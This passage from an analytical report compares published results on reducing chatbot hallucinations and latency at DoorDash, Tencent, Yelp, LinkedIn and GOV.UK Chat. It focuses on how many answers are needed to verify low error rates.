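| DoorDash, 2026 | Hallucinations down 90% | A structured summary replaced raw records in the prompt | Not reported |
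| Tencent | Invented links down from 0.0041% to 0.0003% | Search and model | First token after 3.1 s, up from 2.5 s |
| Yelp | Share of problems resolved doubled | A new chatbot replaced menus and fixed phrases | Not reported |

DoorDash's first result is the most relevant to the pharmacy, but Jia and colleagues don't give the original error rates or say how many answers they checked. The original rates matter because detecting a fall from 10% to 1% takes about 100 answers in each arm, while detecting a fall from 1% to 0.1% takes about 1,050. The check immediately passes any answer that closely resembles a help article, and a language model examines the rest. At the pharmacy, an answer that says "wait two hours" might pass because it closely resembles an article that says "wait four hours".

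Unlike the first, DoorDash's second 90% reduction came from a better prompt, without a new check. The team first measured it in simulated conversations and reports that it carried over to real ones. A company whose model hallucinates often may therefore want to improve the model's input before adding another check.

Tencent's result is the only one of the four that gives the delay both before and after. Li and colleagues say the safety checks, which take 230 milliseconds, don't delay the first token, but they include the checks in a breakdown that adds up to the same 3.1 seconds. Their test can't separate the effects of the new search and the new model. Detecting such a small change in invented links would take about 240,000 answers in each group, which is plausible for a service that has handled millions of questions.

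LinkedIn tested its support assistant by replaying old conversations. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) reports that 4.8% to 6.2% of answers from simpler retrieval systems contained a claim that the help articles didn't support, compared with under 0.1% for the full assistant. The gain came from rules that made the model rely on retrieved text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and GPT-4.1, also from OpenAI, graded them, though the team compared the grader with human labels. Even with a perfect grader, establishing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 answers with no unsupported claims.

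Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports two public pilots of the British government's assistant, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions about subjects such as tax and visas. Accuracy rose from 76% to 90%, and the assistant resisted all 508 attempts to misuse it, according to daily.dev's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*. If those attempts were typical of real attacks, the true success rate of attacks would be below about 0.6%. The assistant answered 88% of the questions it was meant to cover and took 10.7 seconds on average, according to Government Transformation's *GDS reports improved accuracy and user satisfaction in GOV.UK Chat pilots*. Users were happier when testers simulated faster replies.

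These figures cover accuracy, misuse, unanswered questions and delay only for the service as a whole. The team used newer models and made other improvements during the pilots, so the 14-point rise in accuracy can't be credited to any one layer.
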